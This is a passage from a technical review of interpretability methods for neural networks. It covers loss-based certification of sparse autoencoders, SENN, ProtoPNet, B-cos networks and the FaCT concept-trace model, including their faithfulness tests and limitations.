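An SAE passes if the total is lower than the loss from guessing every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Suppose the loss with the SAE is 5 bits, the average change is 1 bit, η is 10% and Δ is 19 bits. The total is 5 + 1 + 1.9 = 7.9 bits before adding the margin, so this SAE would probably pass. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed when enough texts were used. On Llama-3-8B, later layers were much easier to certify than earlier ones, mainly because the reconstructions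 were better and the rest of the model amplified their errors less.

The certificate shows where an SAE loses information, but its standard is low. In the example, the SAE passes even if it adds a full bit to the loss, which typically halves the probability of the correct token. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that they certify the model's predictions, not the meaning of individual features. Korznikov and colleagues found that their soft-frozen SAEs, whose directions had barely moved from random starting points, disturbed next-token predictions about as little as fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU design. Soft-frozen SAEs could therefore probably earn a certificate too.

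## FaCT: concepts built into the network's computation

Post-hoc methods describe a network from the outside, so someone has to check that the description is right. An alternative is to build a model whose own computation is the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends this for models whose decisions deeply affect people's lives. She argues that a separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because then nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

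Even a close match can mislead, as in the ship example. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from a person's age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a rule based on race could reproduce many of the predictions. Her argument allows for partial explanations that are accurate about what they cover, but a user would still need evidence of that accuracy.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues presented FaCT (Faithful Concept Traces) at NeurIPS 2025. It builds concepts into the computation of large image classifiers. The model computes each concept score from pixels and each logit from concept scores, and both steps are sums that can be checked. In earlier models of this kind, only the step from concepts to logits was easy to follow.

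### Earlier models that explain themselves

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a weighted sum of concept scores and let the weights change with the input. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the score of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight for this particular input. Neural networks produce both.

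Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that this form alone makes a model no more interpretable than any other deep network. Suppose a network responds only to grass and gives a zebra photograph a logit of 5. If its only concept is stripes, with a score of 2, the network can set the weight to 2.5. The sum then matches the logit, but the explanation wrongly attributes the logit to stripes instead of grass.

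They therefore add a penalty during training:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

The first term measures how the output changes when the pixels change slightly. J(x) measures how the concept scores change, so the second term is how the output would change if the weights stayed fixed. The penalty is small only if the weights describe the effect of small changes in the concepts. In the zebra example it would be large, because changing the grass changes the output but not the stripes score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also advise against multiplying concepts together, since the effect of each would then depend on the others. On handwritten digits, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy only from 99.11% to 98.7%.

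The penalty keeps the weights steady but not the concept scores. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) altered a picture of a 9 so that its concept scores resembled those of a 2, while SENN still labelled it 9. Across the test pictures, an altered picture's scores were usually closer to those of a different digit than the scores of two unaltered pictures of the same digit were to each other. SENN used these scores to choose the label, so its explanation of that last step was still correct, but a reader could no longer rely on what the scores meant.

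SENN also did poorly on ImageNet. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, measured its accuracy at 58.55%, compared with 65.09% for their own design. However, their model predicts from the underlying network and only trains the concepts to agree with it, so the concepts don't produce the prediction.

Another family of models compares parts of a picture with examples. ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), learns ten prototypes for each bird species. Each prototype is the activation of one patch in a training picture. For a new picture, the network compares every position in a 7 × 7 grid with each prototype and keeps the highest similarity. The logits are weighted sums of these similarities. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 to the head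 of that species and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Chen and colleagues stress that the network actually uses these comparisons to classify the bird.

The network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added noise too faint for people to notice, and ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. In a more realistic test, they compressed the training pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. Similarities for those species fell sharply when the researchers tested the network on uncompressed pictures, which look almost the same to people. The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanation did not reveal this.

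The heatmaps that show where ProtoPNet found a match can also be wrong. ProtoPNet enlarges its grid of similarities to the size of the picture, which assumes that each grid position depends on the pixels at the same place. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-layer network to show that this assumption does not always hold. Each layer moves the top-left pixel's value one step down and to the right, so the value ends up in the bottom-right corner of the grid. The enlarged heatmap then marks the bottom right of the picture, although only the top-left pixel mattered.

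A single patch also may not show whether the match is based on colour, texture or shape, so *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates each prototype with several patches. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) built a bird classifier with prototypes from pictures of cars, and it was still 85% accurate.

### B-cos layers

SENN and ProtoPNet both leave an ordinary deep network to turn pixels into concept scores. FaCT instead uses a B-cos network, a type that Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) introduced in *B-cos Networks*. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. A B-cos unit has no constant. It scales its weights w to length 1 and computes

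output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

Here cos(x, w) is the cosine similarity between the input and the weights, and the designer chooses B, for example 2.

A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2 outputs 5 for the input (3, 4), because w · x is 5 and the cosine is 1. The input (5, 0) has the same length, but w · x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Because a unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the pictures. Böhle and colleagues found that this alignment increased with B.

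For any one input, the cosine is just a number, so it can become part of the weights. For (5, 0), the weights become 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and the output is 0.36 × 5 + 0.48 × 0 = 1.8. In a stack of B-cos layers, each layer turns into a table of weights for this particular picture. Multiplying the tables together gives a single table W(x):

output = W(x) x

Each logit is therefore an exact sum of pixel contributions, with nothing left over. Another picture produces another table.

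Networks with this restriction can still be accurate. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a large B-cos network reached 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet. *COMIX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property to explain predictions through prototypes. On its own, a B-cos network shows only which pixels contributed to a prediction, not which concepts.

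### From pixels to concepts to the logit

FaCT adds the concepts by placing a sparse autoencoder inside a trained B-cos network, whose weights stay fixed:

1. The first part of the B-cos network turns the picture into a grid of activations.
2. The encoder computes concept scores for each position and keeps only the highest, usually 16 or 32. The dictionary contains 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, which all classes share.
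3. The decoder rebuilds the activations from these scores.
4. The rest of the B-cos network computes the logits from the reconstruction alone. FaCT discards the residual.

The decoder has no constants and only B-cos layers follow it, so for a given picture everything after the concept scores amounts to one set of weights:

logit = sum over concepts of (weight × concept score)

Each term is that concept's contribution. The encoder has no constants either. Setting a score to zero is the same as multiplying it by 0, and keeping it is the same as multiplying it by 1, so this step also fits into the weights. It follows that

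concept score = sum over pixels of (weight × pixel value)

If the encoder added a constant of 0.5, that much of the score would not belong to any pixel.

In a toy version, a photograph has a wheels score of 3 and a yellow score of 4, and the decoder passes both unchanged to the B-cos unit from the earlier example. The logit for "school bus" is 5, of which wheels contribute 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and yellow contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

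The same arithmetic can measure how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. In a photograph of a school bus, a concept for curves in an early layer contributed 2.9% of the score for wheels in a later layer.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used FaCT to examine a misclassified basketball picture, which the model labelled "volleyball" with a logit of 3.7, against 3.0 for "basketball". They showed six concepts, four of which contributed to both classes. Those four looked like balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs, so the confusion is understandable. The contributions of all the concepts add up exactly to the logit, but according to the percentages in the *FaCT* slides, the six that a reader sees supplied only about 35% of the positive contributions, averaged over the two logits.

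### Accuracy and consistency

The sparse autoencoder reduces accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3% compared with the unmodified B-cos network, across three architectures and several layers. On a collection of bird pictures, it lost less than 1%. It also added less than 0.2 milliseconds to the processing time per picture.

To measure whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different pictures, *FaCT* introduces the C²-score. People's labels for object parts would be a poor standard, because they omit many of the model's concepts, such as grass or a helmet. The score relies instead on the vision model DINOv2, which gives each region of a picture a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar content. For each picture, the researchers average these numbers over all the pixels, giving more weight to pixels that contributed more to the concept score.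 They then calculate the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of pictures. The mean of these similarities, weighted by the concept scores, is the concept's consistency, and

C² = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of a random concept

The random concept, which highlights arbitrary regions, had a consistency of almost 0 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class, because pictures of the same thing resemble each other anyway. The score subtracts this baseline, so a concept that occurs in only one class and has a consistency of 0.6 scores 0.2, while a concept shared by many classes keeps nearly its full value.

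In a late layer of ResNet-50, FaCT scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual numbers in the B-cos network's activations, known as channels. FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than CRAFT's, but some of that advantage may come from the different network or the sharper maps. CRAFT ran on an ordinary ResNet-50, and its concept maps were enlarged from a coarse grid.

A concept that blends grass and fur could still get a good C²-score if the two always appear together, and the score doesn't measure how the model uses a concept.

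In the user study, 38 volunteers rated concepts from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they were. Each concept appeared as ten pictures that activated it strongly. The study included 200 concepts from FaCT and 60 channels from the B-cos network. Each FaCT concept had two versions, one with maps of the pixel contributions and one without. The researchers split the volunteers into ten groups so that nobody saw both versions of a concept.

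Volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels. The maps raised the ratings for early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. For a concept that highlighted the background, the rise was 3 points, because people couldn't guess what the pictures had in common without the maps. The C²-score also matched people's judgements to some extent. Its ranking of late-layer concepts correlated positively with every volunteer's ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38 volunteers.

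The effect of the maps is uncertain because only about four people rated each version. The researchers also plotted the comparison for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without maps. Some of those scores will have been low by chance, so new raters would probably have given higher scores even without maps. Like the matching task for ICE, the study is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

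### Do the contributions predict the effect of a change?

*FaCT* describes its explanations as "faithful-by-design". The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit, and the prediction can't bypass the concepts. But the weights depend on the concept scores, so removing one concept changes the weights of the others. If wheels contributed 1.8 to a logit of 5, the logit without them wouldn't necessarily be 3.2.

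The toy school bus shows the difference. Without wheels, the scores are 0 for wheels and 4 for yellow. The weighted sum is 3.2 and the cosine is 0.8, so the logit is 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56. Without yellow, the scores are 3 and 0, and the logit is 1.08.

| | Wheels | Yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1.80 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fall in the logit when the concept is removed | 2.44 | 3.92 | 6.36 |

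A small change in a concept's score can also affect the logit differently than its weight implies. If the wheels score is 5 and the yellow score is 0, the weight for yellow is 0.48, but raising the yellow score slightly increases the logit at twice that rate. SENN's penalty would discourage this mismatch, but FaCT has no equivalent.

The gap can be larger in other models. Suppose a bicycle logit is the product of a wheels score of 2 and a frame score of 3. An equal split credits each concept with 3, but removing either one takes away all 6. Crediting wheels with 6 and the frame with 0 would also add up to the logit. FaCT's architecture determines the split by counting the cosine as part of the weights. This is a reasonable convention, but other splits could also add up to the logit.

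Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested their contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance, using eight pictures from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The logit and the accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by contribution than when they used derivatives or Sobol indices, especially in earlier layers. This is useful evidence that concepts with large contributions usually have large effects. But the test compares rankings, so it doesn't show how closely the size of a contribution matches the effect of removing that concept. The Sobol indices were also at a disadvantage because, with thousands of concepts, the researchers could run only 4 sets of random variations, whereas CRAFT uses 32. Even 4 sets took more than 32,000 runs per picture.

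The test also revealed a few concepts that were active in every picture. Deleting them from an early layer made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which an autoencoder without constants has no other way to store. If so, they partly replace the constants that were removed. Their contributions count towards the sum but do little to explain why one picture differs from another. When the researchers left these concepts in place, accuracy no longer collapsed, and ranking by contribution still worked best.

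FaCT makes it easy to measure the effect of a change directly. A user can set a concept score to zero, run the rest of the model and report the new logit next to the contribution. The result is exact for that edit, but it has the usual weakness of deletion tests. Removing the wheels from the photograph itself could also change many other concept scores.

### What the concepts mean, and which model they explain

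FaCT computes the concept scores, but people still have to decide what each concept stands for. A map of pixel contributions shows which region of the image a score came from, but not which property of that region mattered. Sixt and colleagues found the same difficulty with ICE.

Automatic naming doesn't remove the problem. The researchers used a CLIP-based program to match the concepts from the basketball picture to English words, and chose the best of its top three suggestions for each concept. "Balls" and "jerseys" fit well, but the concept they had described as a person in a sports shirt became "rugby", and the one for limbs became "flexible". They acknowledge that faithful explanations can still contain concepts that nobody understands, and some of FaCT's concepts got low ratings.

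The concepts also depend on how the autoencoder is set up. Dictionaries trained with different limits on how many concepts could be active at once had a stability score of 0.70 to 0.76. With a post-hoc autoencoder, such differences raise doubts about which dictionary describes the network. In FaCT, each dictionary is part of a different model, so two models could give a picture the same label using different concepts, and each explanation could still be accurate for its own model.

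For the same reason, FaCT can't explain a model that is already in use. A hospital that wanted to know why its current classifier had flagged a scan would learn only how FaCT classifies the scan. Even the B-cos network inside FaCT may give a different answer when it runs without the autoencoder, because it then has access to the residual. To use FaCT's explanations, the hospital would have to replace its classifier with FaCT and accept any difference in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues similarly proposed deploying ICE's approximate model in place of the original.
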